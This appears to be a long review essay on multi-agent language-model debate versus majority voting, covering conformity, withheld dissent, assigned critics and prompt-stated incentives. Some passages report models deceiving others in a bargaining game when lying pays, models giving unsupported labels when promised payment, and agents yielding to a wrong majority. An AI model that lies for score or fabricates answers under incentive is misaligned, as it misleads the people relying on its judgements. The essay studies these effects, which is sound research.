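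Mixing models did not change the outcome. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each with nine votes drawn from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, and the gap was almost the same on a second set of problems. Five-agent teams made from four different models, with one used twice, matched their controls overall. Giving the agents personalities lowered scores. Teams with three nearly identical personalities scored 7.3 points lower on common-sense questions than teams that debated without personalities, and more varied personalities recovered only part of the loss.

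These experiments support a literal reading of premise 2. Agents switched from wrong to right on 7.6% of agent–question pairs and from right to wrong on 4.0%. When the first-round majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time and uniform teams 42.9%. These overturning rates exclude the cases where debate overturned a correct majority. Debate did fix errors, but a vote among nine independent answers fixed at least as many.

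Nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6% before any exchange and 87.2% after one, and it stayed there through the fifth round.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that makes debate look worse than it is. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, and a long debate can fill it. The agent then has no room to reply and returns an empty answer, which the scoring program marks as wrong. When seven copies of one model debated, at least 93% of the final answers were empty on three tasks. In one comparison, fixing the problem reduced debate's deficit against the vote from 1.84 points to 0.06. Earlier reports that debate is harmful may contain the same error if nobody checked for empty answers.

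### Peers or a second look

An agent in a debate sees other agents' answers and gets a second chance at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated these two effects. Ten copies of a small model answered hard mathematics or exam questions over three rounds and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it got the same instruction to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote in percent.

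| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Exam questions, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

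Self-correction scored higher than debate in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. In five rows, reasoning about the wrong problem did better than reasoning about the right one. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that unrelated reasoning might still contain useful arithmetic, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents read their peers' arguments and learn from them.

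When Qwen agents debated exam questions, those with right answers switched to wrong ones 12.9% of the time, and those with wrong answers switched to right ones 18.9% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this a net benefit and attribute the team's poor result to the final vote. But a single Qwen agent was right on 57.3% of these questions, so at those rates 100 agents would lose about 7.4 right answers and gain about 8.1, which leaves hardly any benefit that could have been lost in the vote. Debate failed much more clearly for Ministral agents on mathematics, where right answers became wrong 70.0% of the time and wrong answers became right 10.7% of the time.

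These were small models that saw only a shortened version of each argument. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-4o, and showed the agents their peers' reasoning. Five agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder set of exam questions, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. For 1,040 of these, each agent answered again under three separate conditions, starting from its first answer each time: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them.

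The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, and without that control many of these changes would have looked like an effect of reading peers' reasoning. Individual agents did become more accurate after reading it. On the disputed questions, their accuracy was 36.9% at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the reasoning. But the group did no better than when its agents reconsidered alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, compared with 76.22% for a vote on the first answers. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made the majority right on 107 more questions and wrong on 107 others, and it used 57% more tokens.

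Agents can become more accurate on average without making their majority vote more accurate. In a group of five, an increase from three correct agents to five raises average accuracy but leaves the vote unchanged, while a decrease from three to two reverses the outcome. The improvement in this experiment largely occurred in groups whose verdict it could not change, or was cancelled by losses in groups where the vote was close.

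### When agents have something to check

The best matched comparison in favour of debate is *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on online shopping data. The model had to infer product attributes that the description does not state, such as the heel height of a shoe, from a photograph and a title. Each method used ten calls to the model. On a test set of 1,610 products, two agents debating over five rounds scored 87.91% and a majority vote scored 86.69%. Huang and Caragea suggest that debate lets agents test their assumptions by comparing the text with the picture, which separate votes cannot do.

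The real margin is probably smaller, because the 87.91% uses the best result from any round in each of the five product categories. Another table in the paper gives 86.83% for two agents after five rounds, which is 0.14 points above the vote, or about two products. The result after two rounds is better evidence. With four calls, debate scored 87.42%, beating a vote of ten by 0.7 points, or about twelve products. However, Huang and Caragea chose two rounds as the best setting from results on these same products, and a debater's calls are longer than a voter's.

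In one pairing of unequal models, Llama 3.2 debated GPT-4o. The weaker model corrected many of its own answers, and the stronger one got worse. This is what would happen if the agents averaged their views without judging the arguments.

Hao and colleagues tested more directly whether agents count their peers' answers or check them. They controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. After the exchange, agents were right 5.6% of the time with no right peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One right peer among four made little difference, much as the tally model would predict.

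Reasons also swayed agents towards wrong answers, so an agent that responds to arguments can do worse than one that only counts its peers' answers. In another experiment, a single peer put forward a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78.2% when the peer added general text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument about the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so far less often, at 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%. Hao and colleagues had deliberately picked cases in which agents seemed likely to switch, so the rates are higher than in an ordinary debate. But the plausible wrong argument was the most persuasive for every model they tested, including a third, Qwen3-Plus.

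Exchange can beat a vote only if agents can tell a sound objection from a persuasive one. They can do so with B's objection about the insurance, because C can check the booking record. If C finds no insurance there, A's proposal should lose its weight no matter how many agents made it. The theorem's assumption then fails, but this helps because the right answer counts for more.

Agents do not always check the errors that they could check. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate among Qwen agents did far worse than a vote on arithmetic, even though sums are easy to verify. Those agents had no calculator, and their instructions described the other answers only as advice. An airline agent, by contrast, has a tool that returns the actual record. The question-answering experiments gave agents no comparable tool, so they may understate what critique can do when one agent can direct another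 to a document.

Agents have a stronger reason to exchange messages when one of them has private information. Ferreira and colleagues note that in research on supervising AI, debate has succeeded most clearly when one side knows something the other does not. Suppose that only B has read the booking record. A and C outvote B and cancel the booking, but one message from B reporting the missing insurance should change their minds. An agent in the tally model would count that message as one vote against two, although it contains the fact that settles the case.

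When nothing prevents it, giving one agent both the conversation and the record is simpler than a debate. Private information justifies a debate mainly when the agents cannot pool what they know beforehand, for example because access is restricted or the documents are too long for one model. Otherwise the debate only repairs a problem the designer created by dividing the information.

### Choosing which cases to debate

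Most debates don't change the result, so designers would like to hold only the ones that help. The obvious rule is to debate only when the agents' first proposals differ. Hao and colleagues used this rule in their experiment, so their agents debated only about a fifth of the questions.

A trigger based on disagreement saves money but misses the errors that all the agents share, so it works only as well as premise 1 holds. A single GPT-4o agent was right on 75.1% of all questions and on 36.9% of the disputed ones, so it must have been right on roughly 86% of the undisputed ones. About one unanimous answer in seven was therefore wrong, and those errors account for nearly half of all wrong majorities. Kohli's panel of nine different models did much better by this measure, since few of its errors were unanimous.

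Huang and Caragea recommend adding a round of debate only for difficult cases and stopping once the last round improves accuracy by less than a chosen amount. The stopping rule is hard to apply outside a test, because an operator without an answer key cannot tell whether accuracy has improved. Their results suggest that the gain from debate depends on the model. One exchange added 4.6 points for the weak model Phi-3.5 and only 1.3 for GPT-o1, and it roughly doubled the waiting time for both.

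Hao and colleagues tried to predict the effect of an exchange from nine measures of the agents' first answers. Their statistical model scored 0.80 at predicting which agents would adopt a peer's answer, but only 0.66 at predicting which would abandon a right answer for a wrong one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then took the 20% of agents most likely to switch and instructed them to judge independently. Harmful switches among these agents fell by 1.4 points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change.

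A similar instruction worked well when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select agents that had started with the right answer, had kept it when they reconsidered alone and seemed likely to give way to their peers. Accuracy in that group rose by 14.6 points. So the instruction could protect right answers, but the predictor could not identify which answers were right.

A trigger that only avoids harm would not save much either, because on 826 of the 1,040 disputed questions, reading peers' reasoning rather than reconsidering alone made no difference to whether the majority was right. A perfect trigger would have held a debate only on the 107 questions where the majority was right only with debate, and would have gained 2.2 points over all 4,900 questions.

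Hao and colleagues conclude that a practical system would need a verifier or some other signal of which answers are correct. Agents that handle bookings have a partial signal, since an objection like B's refers to a record that the other agents can open. A system could hold a debate only when an objection cites evidence that the other agents can check, though none of these five studies tested this rule.

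## Dissent that is voiced, withheld or assigned

Agents can debate checkable evidence only if one of them raises an objection. Premise 3 holds that agents say so when they disagree, but a transcript is poor evidence of whether they do. Suppose B first proposes to refuse the refund and then, after reading A and C, writes that it agrees to cancel the booking. A may have persuaded B by pointing to an insurance purchase that B had overlooked. B may also have agreed only in words, and would still propose a refusal if the software asked it in private. Or B may have adopted the others' answer without being given a new reason, and would now propose cancelling in private too.

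B's message could be the same in all of these cases, but a debate is meant to produce only persuasion. The system could still recover B's objection by asking for it if B has yielded in words only, but not if B has adopted the majority's answer, because B then no longer has an objection.

Objections can be just as hard to interpret. If B's instructions tell it to oppose every proposal, it will object to this cancellation whether or not the customer has insurance.

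### When a correct minority can grow

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a team that chooses between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a private answer, makes a public statement and sees only the others' statements. If most of those statements match its private answer, the agent states that answer. If most contradict it, the agent states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate, and its own answer otherwise.

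An agent that goes along with the majority then adopts the majority's answer as its private one with probability a, the internalisation rate. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it, and is more likely to do so when more of the statements it sees contradict it. If all of them do, it reconsiders with probability ρ. An agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer with probability r.

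The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which this reconsidering turns wrong answers into right ones minus the rate at which it does the reverse:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1).

The model's main result concerns a very large team in which almost every agent is wrong. An agent with the right answer then always faces a wrong majority. With probability c it withholds, and it then loses the right answer with probability a, so the expected loss is ca. With probability 1 − c it states the right answer. It may reconsider and go wrong, at rate ρ(1 − r), but its statement also makes others reconsider, and on average ρr of them become right. The expected gain from speaking up is therefore (1 − c)γ. Each right agent in one round becomes, on average,

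1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

right agents in the next. The minority grows when (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which is the same as requiring c to be below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

Suppose half of the agents who withhold dissent lose the right answer (a = 0.5), and each agent who speaks up produces a net gain of 0.6 right agents (γ = 0.6). The right minority then grows only if the share who withhold, c, is below c*, about 0.55. If ten agents among thousands start out right and c = 0.4, four withhold and two of them lose the right answer, while the six who speak up add 3.6. The ten become 11.6, a factor of 1.16. At c = 0.7, seven withhold and 3.5 lose the right answer, while the three who speak up add only 1.8. The ten become 8.3, a factor of 0.83, and the minority eventually disappears.

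These factors assume that others read a statement immediately, whereas in the full model they read it one round later. With ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, the long-run factors are about 1.11 and 0.87, but the threshold stays the same.

When a is zero, c* is 1, so a team can recover from almost any amount of withholding as long as its agents privately keep their own answers. Candour does not help when γ is zero or negative, as in the martingale theorem, where exchange favours neither right nor wrong answers. The threshold also disappears if each agent sees only one other, because a lone objection is then all the agent sees.

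### Hidden profiles and nine models

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues needed tasks on which most agents start out wrong but could find the right answer together. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile. Each member knows only some of the facts, including some that the others lack, and those facts favour the wrong option. The group can identify the right option only by pooling what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of their human groups chose the best option when everyone had all the information, but only 18% did when the information was split up.

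In the version for language models, five agents form a hiring panel and choose between two candidates. Each fact is a positive finding about one candidate. All findings count equally, and the stronger candidate has more of them overall. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary panellist also has one private finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so it sees four for the weaker and three for the stronger and picks the wrong candidate. An informed panellist has four private findings for the stronger candidate, enough to pick correctly alone. Each panel had between zero and three informed members.

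The panel discussed each case for three rounds. In every round, each agent published a recommendation and could disclose one of its private findings. Each agent was also asked separately for its recommendation again and told that nobody on the panel would see the answer. The gain from discussion is the accuracy of the final majority minus the accuracy of the majority before discussion.

Mansuri and colleagues ran this with nine models under three instructions. In the first, they told agents to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else. In the second, they gave no guidance on this. In the third, they told agents to defer to the emerging consensus unless they were certain it was wrong, and said that the evaluation would include team cohesion. Agents stated the majority's answer more often as the pressure to conform increased. The further a team's withholding rate was above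 its own c*, the less the team gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two other tests, HiddenBench and the medical test MedEInst.

The pattern was unclear on a third benchmark, the multi-step question set MuSiQue. The net correction rate was negative in every setting, so under the model no recovery was possible, yet discussion produced a small gain. Mansuri and colleagues suggest that wrong free-text answers varied too much to form a majority, and that findings stayed visible once an agent had disclosed them.

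The "private belief" in these experiments is only an answer to a separate query. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured what a model believes. When they asked for the private and public answers in one reply, the estimated internalisation rate changed, though the withholding rate was more stable.

Their measure of withholding can also include real changes of mind. It counts every round in which an agent states the majority's answer after giving a different private answer in the round before, even if a new finding persuaded the agent in between. In that case, the new private answer matches the statement, so the round also counts as internalisation. The method can identify agents that yielded only in words, because their private answers still differ from their statements, but it cannot distinguish an agent that had good reasons to change its mind from one that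 merely followed the others.

Models that reason at length before answering withheld dissent less often than the others, but they remained above their thresholds under all three instructions because their private answers moved along with their statements. Switching reasoning off, or to the lowest setting in one case, raised the gain from discussion in all six models tested this way, but did not consistently change how often they withheld dissent. Mansuri and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes agents internalise the majority's answer.

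That may be partly right, but in most of the rounds that counted as withholding, the evidence the agents had shared also favoured the majority, so a reasoning agent that changed its answer may have been following the evidence. The problem is then what the agents disclosed. Reasoning models tended to share findings that supported their own choice and keep back those that didn't. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, more often shared enough evidence to settle the case, but used that evidence less well. The hiring task also only requires an agent to count findings, so agents probably lost little by answering without reasoning. Reasoning could matter more when applying an airline policy with several conditions.

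In a further experiment, Mansuri and colleagues registered their predictions, then set c themselves by overwriting what the agents said in public. When the software made every agent repeat the visible majority, the gain almost vanished. This was nearly inevitable, since agents that can only repeat the majority can hardly overturn it. When the software instead published every agent's private answer, the gain rose for GPT-4o-mini but barely changed for GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Ling 3.0 Flash, which were already giving the same answer in public and in private.

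With no instruction about conformity, premise 3 roughly held for three of the four models. They gave the answers they would have given in private, and they did not dissent because their private answers had changed too.

What an agent knows also affects whether it speaks up. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out one option. They withheld most on MedEInst, where most private facts are neutral and even the crucial one is weak compared with the shared case description. B's discovery that the customer has no insurance is like a HiddenBench fact, because it rules out the cancellation by itself.

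The experiments give less support to the model's explanation of why teams recover. Mansuri and colleagues checked whether agents reconsider more when they see more dissent, and found that they did in only a minority of settings. Teams that started with a wrong majority also recovered more often than the model predicted, and they did so when private findings reached the group. The threshold is useful for ranking teams, but it treats each statement as only a vote, and much of the correction came from the facts that agents disclosed.

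### What an agent that yields still computes

A private query produces another statement, so it cannot show what happens inside the model. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, instead looked at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model first has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

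Ni and Zou first had an agent answer questions alone and kept only those it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou applied a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a middle layer into the words the model is disposed to produce. They recorded how often the unstated step was among the lens's top 100 word fragments, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means the step appeared no more often than the unrelated place.

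The table covers agents that gave in to their peers. In the last two columns, the software had hidden the agent's own first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in | Score for the original step | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

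In three of the models, agents that had switched to the wrong answer still represented the step that leads to the right one. Llama agents barely did so unless the software hid their first answer.

Ni and Zou call such an agent a silent dissenter, but they use "dissent" to mean the represented step, not a belief. The last column shows why, since agents represented the step even when they could not see their earlier answer, so the model can work it out again from the question. A model that reads about the Sagrada Familia may compute "Spain" whatever answer it is about to give, much as a person reciting a wrong answer might still think of the right country. The agents that gave in also represented the step behind their peers' answer more often than agents that had only been shown a mention of that answer.

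Agents can also score low without being persuaded. In a control, a coordinator ordered agents to state a wrong answer regardless of what they believed. They obeyed, and the scores fell to 0.25 for the smaller Qwen model and almost zero for the others, although nobody had argued for the answer.

Ni and Zou tested whether the original step still affected the answer by artificially strengthening it in the activations. In the smaller Qwen model, this made the original answer the most likely one again in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated step. In the larger Qwen model, the figures were 19% and 9%. Strengthening the original step had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Reading the activations did not help with voting. In all four models, when copies of the model debated freely, the most common stated answer after one round was at least as accurate as the answer the activations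 favoured.

The most practical result for designers may be how much it matters whether an agent can see its own first answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when it could not. The standard debate prompt includes the agent's earlier response, and dropping it to save tokens could make some agents give in far more often. Llama showed the opposite effect, so designers would have to test each model. The questions were also ones the models knew well, and the scripted peers offered no arguments. Hidden ballots would remove this kind of pressure during a vote but not during the discussion before it.

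### Sincere and assigned objections

One remedy for agents that give in too easily is to assign one of them to argue against the prevailing view, as human groups have long done with a devil's advocate. Research on people suggests that assigned dissent works less well than real disagreement.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants decided on compensation in a legal case and saw arguments the experimenters had written beforehand. Two supposed group members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. A third, person B, argued for a high amount. The experimenters told some participants that this was B's true opinion and others that B had been asked to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both conditions, so any difference in participants' responses came from whether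 they thought B was sincere.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates and authentic dissenters, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their initial view. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist), Nemeth argues that a person who truly holds another view stimulates others to think, but nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a sincere challenge frees others from the majority even when the challenger is wrong.

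The best evidence for sincere dissent comes from a study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who gave 135 three-person groups a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed found the right candidate significantly more often, even when nobody had preferred that candidate at the start, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit in 1985. In their study, 12% of groups with conflicting preferences chose correctly, compared with 24% of groups without them, but their method of creating the conflict had not worked well.

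Assigned dissent has some value. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, earlier reviews found that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, though the benefit may come from the structure it imposes on the discussion. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested an AI agent in this role with 45 design students in three groups. The agent challenged one group's proposals from the point of view of the people affected. A second group read written steps based on the agent's instructions, and a third only reviewed their own work. The first two groups both reconsidered and revised their proposals more than the third. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from the questions, although the agent led students to generate and discard more ideas. The study measured reconsideration and changes, which may not have made the designs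 better.

It is unclear how far the human results apply to AI agents, because part of the effect depends on listeners knowing whether the objector is sincere. C sees only B's text unless the software also reveals B's instructions. C's main problem, however, is how much it can infer from the fact that B objected.

Suppose 20 of every 100 proposed cancellations break the policy. If B objects only when it finds something wrong, it might object to 16 of those 20 and, by mistake, to 8 of the 80 permitted ones. Two thirds of its objections are then correct, so an objection is a strong warning even before anyone reads the reasons. If B is instructed to object every time, only 20% of its objections are correct, which is just the share of all proposals that break the policy. The others can then learn only from B's reasons, and those may be weak because B has to argue against the 80 permitted cancellations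 too.

There is also evidence that asking models to disagree more can backfire. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) varied how much a "devil" agent was told to agree with an "angel" agent, which significantly affected accuracy on six datasets. The setting chosen for the full set of medical exam questions was 90% agreement, which suggests that a mostly agreeable critic did better than a contrary one. The same prompts had little effect on ChatEval, another debate system. These tests used 2023 models, so the best percentage may have changed since. Kaesberg and colleagues' more recent instruction to be critical also brought little improvement.

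Newer models change their tone on request, but this has little effect on their positions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had teams of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions, with an instruction to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each turn. Depending on the team, agents reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly turns and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model, which saw neither the instructions nor these reports, mostly judged that the text expressed the level of agreement the agents had reported. But agents ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

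Agents rarely switched options, but in debates between two agents, one that reported strong agreement with the other's mild objection switched every time in two of the three kinds of team and 55% of the time in the third. Agents that answered a mild objection with mild disagreement almost never switched. Qian's questions had no right answer and no record to consult, so a factual objection might have changed more positions. Still, the results show that agents can produce a heated transcript without changing their positions.

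### Dissent kept on record

A system can also record objections while letting the majority decide. Prakash's protocol, Deliberative Collective Intelligence, ends every session with a document that contains the chosen option, unresolved objections, a minority report and conditions for reopening the decision. The minority report gives the position, reasons and confidence of each agent that still disagrees. The four agents include a Challenger assigned to look for weak points.

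Prakash compared the protocol with other methods on 45 written tasks, such as designing software or analysing a policy. A language model graded the results from 1 to 10.

| | Structured deliberation | One agent | Unstructured debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, all 45 tasks | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 |
| Five hidden-profile tasks | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
| Five tasks with strong disagreement | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.24 |
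| Five routine tasks | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 |
| Results with a minority report | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Objections listed per task | 3.8 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| Risks listed per task | 4.3 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Tokens per task | 237,565 | 3,809 | 9,458 |

Structured deliberation beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points on the 40 non-routine tasks. Over all 45 tasks, the lead was 0.49 points, which could be due to chance. About 60% of the 0.95-point lead comes from ten software design tasks, on which unstructured debate did unusually badly. Prakash included five tasks with strong disagreement to test whether preserving dissent helps, and on those structured deliberation scored slightly below unstructured debate.

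A single agent scored 0.60 points higher overall than the protocol, at a small fraction of the cost. The protocol did better only on the hidden-profile tasks. The single agent was given the full problem in those tasks, so they tested whether a system can combine partial views and provide little evidence of whether agents would reveal facts that only they knew.

The 98% figure shows that the agents followed the format. A large difference was certain because the protocol requires a minority report and the other methods don't. The number of problems each method raised is a better measure. The single agent listed about twice as many objections and more than twice as many risks, though no one had assigned it to dissent. These counts don't show whether the objections were good, but they give no sign that four agents and a Challenger found more good ones.

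A minority report could help an airline choose which decisions to audit, though it can't stop a refund that has already gone out. An auditor who checked only the disputed cases in Kohli's panel would have found most of its mistakes. This works only if agents dissent selectively. When 98% of sessions produce a minority report, the auditor has to read all of them to find the ones that matter.

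## What a stake is, and whether it affects a language model

At least in theory, an agent that loses something whenever its objection proves wrong has a reason to object selectively. Under Premise 4, the amount agents risk is also evidence about who is right. Both ideas depend on what counts as a stake, because a prompt can mention bets and penalties even when no agent can lose anything.

A stake is something an agent loses, under a rule fixed beforehand, if its judgement proves wrong. An operator who replaces an agent after a bad week has punished it, but the agent had staked nothing, because no rule linked its judgements to the replacement. A five-point deduction for every objection is not a stake either. It might make the agent object less often, but the agent would lose the points whether or not the objection was right.

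### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose B says it is 90% sure the cancellation breaks the policy. If the policy turns out to allow it, B loses nothing, so its statement is not a stake. It becomes one if the software scores the 90% against the outcome and B loses something for a bad score, such as weight in later decisions.

Alternatively, B's prompt might only describe a stake, such as losing 50 points for a wrong judgement, while no program keeps count. The description may still change what B writes, since any text in the prompt can do that. Most experiments on incentives for language models use stakes that are only described.

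When a budget carries over from one task to the next, a loss limits how much an agent can bet later. If agent B has 100 points for the day and loses 50 on the first case, it can risk at most 50 on the next one. This limit applies even though the points have no value outside the system. A loss on the day's last case has no such effect unless the balance carries over to the next day.

A reputation score that sets B's future influence is a stake if B's wrong judgements lower it. If the score falls whenever B disagrees with the majority, B is penalised even when it is right, which discourages the dissent that deliberation depends on.

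The last case is money belonging to the agent's operator. If the operator has to compensate the airline for each wrongful refund, the operator has a stake, but the agent has one only if the loss also affects it, for example by reducing what it may spend on later tasks.

### What a stake could do

People who propose stakes may have quite different benefits in mind, and each depends on different facts about the agents.

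| Possible benefit | What has to be true | Must the agent act to avoid losses? |
|---|---|---|
| More effort | The agent can do better work, and the prospect of a loss makes it do so | Yes |
| Visible confidence | The agent has some information about when it is likely to be right, and it stakes more in those cases | No |
| Influence for agents that have been right | Agents that were right before tend to be right again, and the software keeps an accurate count | No |

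Only the first benefit requires the model to change its behaviour to avoid a loss. An agent can stake more when it is surer because its instructions tell it to, and the software can shift influence between agents that do not know it is counting their points. Two of the three arguments for stakes therefore still hold even if losing points does not affect how language models behave.

### Promises and threats in the prompt

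In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving a small Sudoku. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. Accuracy was 68.6% with a prompt that promised $0.50 per correct answer, 68.1% with one that ruled out payment, and 68.5% with one that didn't mention payment.

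Nobody paid the bonus, so the experiment tested only the effect of mentioning a reward. Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages make a large effect unlikely. A small effect would have been hard to detect because the models already solved four of the tasks at least 90% of the time.

A reasoning model can write a longer or shorter chain of reasoning before it answers, so Belotti and colleagues go too far in suggesting that a model has no effort to adjust on the grounds that each query sets off a fixed computation. Other experiments also show that a prompt's wording can change the quality of a model's work.

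*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) offered seven models outcomes they seemed to prefer. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of different groups of people or animals, and the researchers fitted a ranking to its choices. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won.

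A panel of language models compared the texts without being shown the outcomes. It picked the text written for a high-ranked outcome over the one for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Chance would give 50%. Letting the writing models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference.

The same panel did detect the effects of other changes to the prompt. Texts written after the model was urged to perform well won 76.8% of comparisons with texts written without that urging. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. When success would fund something harmful, the texts won 40.5% of comparisons with texts that had no outcome attached. So the prompt could change how well the models wrote, but a preferred outcome did not make them write better.

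This contrast is less clear-cut than it looks, because the exhortation also stressed how important the competition was, which is itself a statement about the stakes. Length may also explain part of the improvement, since the exhortation made incident reports 66 words longer on average and the panel tended to prefer longer reports.

A penalty had a clearer effect when it changed which option scored best. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) measured how often six models misled others in six settings. In a bargaining game, two copies of a model divided 100 tokens in proportion to the value each claimed to place on them, so a copy could get more tokens by exaggerating. The rules subtracted 0, 80 or 250 from the score for a misstatement. At 250, lying could never improve the score, and the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model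 without reasoning, barely changed.

Zaman and colleagues measure an incentive's effect as a slope, meaning how much behaviour changes as the incentive grows. The average slope, ignoring direction, was 0.250 in the bargaining game and 0.181 in a committee task where the incentive was also part of the payoff. In the four settings where the prompt only restated a goal the agent already had, it ranged from 0.010 to 0.079. They conclude that stated incentives have no effect unless the task's structure supports them.

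Some models differed from these averages. In one of those four settings, where an agent sorted email, the slope was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4, while the other four models were at or below 0.042. Zaman and colleagues also caution that slopes from different tasks are not directly comparable, which weakens the contrast between the two groups of settings. The experiments measured honesty, so they do not show that a penalty makes an agent judge a case more accurately.

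The bargaining tokens were as fictional as the $0.50 bonus, but the penalty, unlike the bonus, changed which choice scored highest. A model that aims for the highest score can calculate that lying loses more than it gains, even if it has no dislike of losing.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on more than 1,300 tasks with various prefixes, such as a promise of $1,000. The motivating prefixes raised the models' self-reported motivation, but their effects on performance varied between models. Prefixes that called the task pointless or too difficult lowered both self-reported motivation and performance.

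One of their results suggests that stakes have an effect. In every model except Llama, threatening a loss of money raised reported motivation, effort and performance more than promising a gain did. Of these prompts, this threat came closest to describing a stake in the strict sense. However, it also made the answers longer, and a language model graded the effort and performance. Such a grader may score longer answers higher.

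Incentives can also make a model perform worse. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on labelling people's attributes from texts that did not always state them, so the correct response was sometimes to abstain. One sentence promising pay for any answer except an abstention raised unsupported occupation labels from 17.0% to 29.3%. Threatening to remove the annotator for low accuracy raised them to 25.7%, even though the accurate response was to abstain. The same kind of threat could push B to give a verdict on a cancellation when the record does not settle it.

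Praise can also change the kind of error a model makes. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B the same mathematical problems with prompts that praised either caution or confidence. The model made four confident errors when the prompt praised caution and eight when it praised confidence. At the higher reasoning setting, its accuracy was 79.2% with the caution prompt and 66.7% with the confidence prompt, but the difference was only three answers in 24. At the medium setting, accuracy was the same with both prompts.

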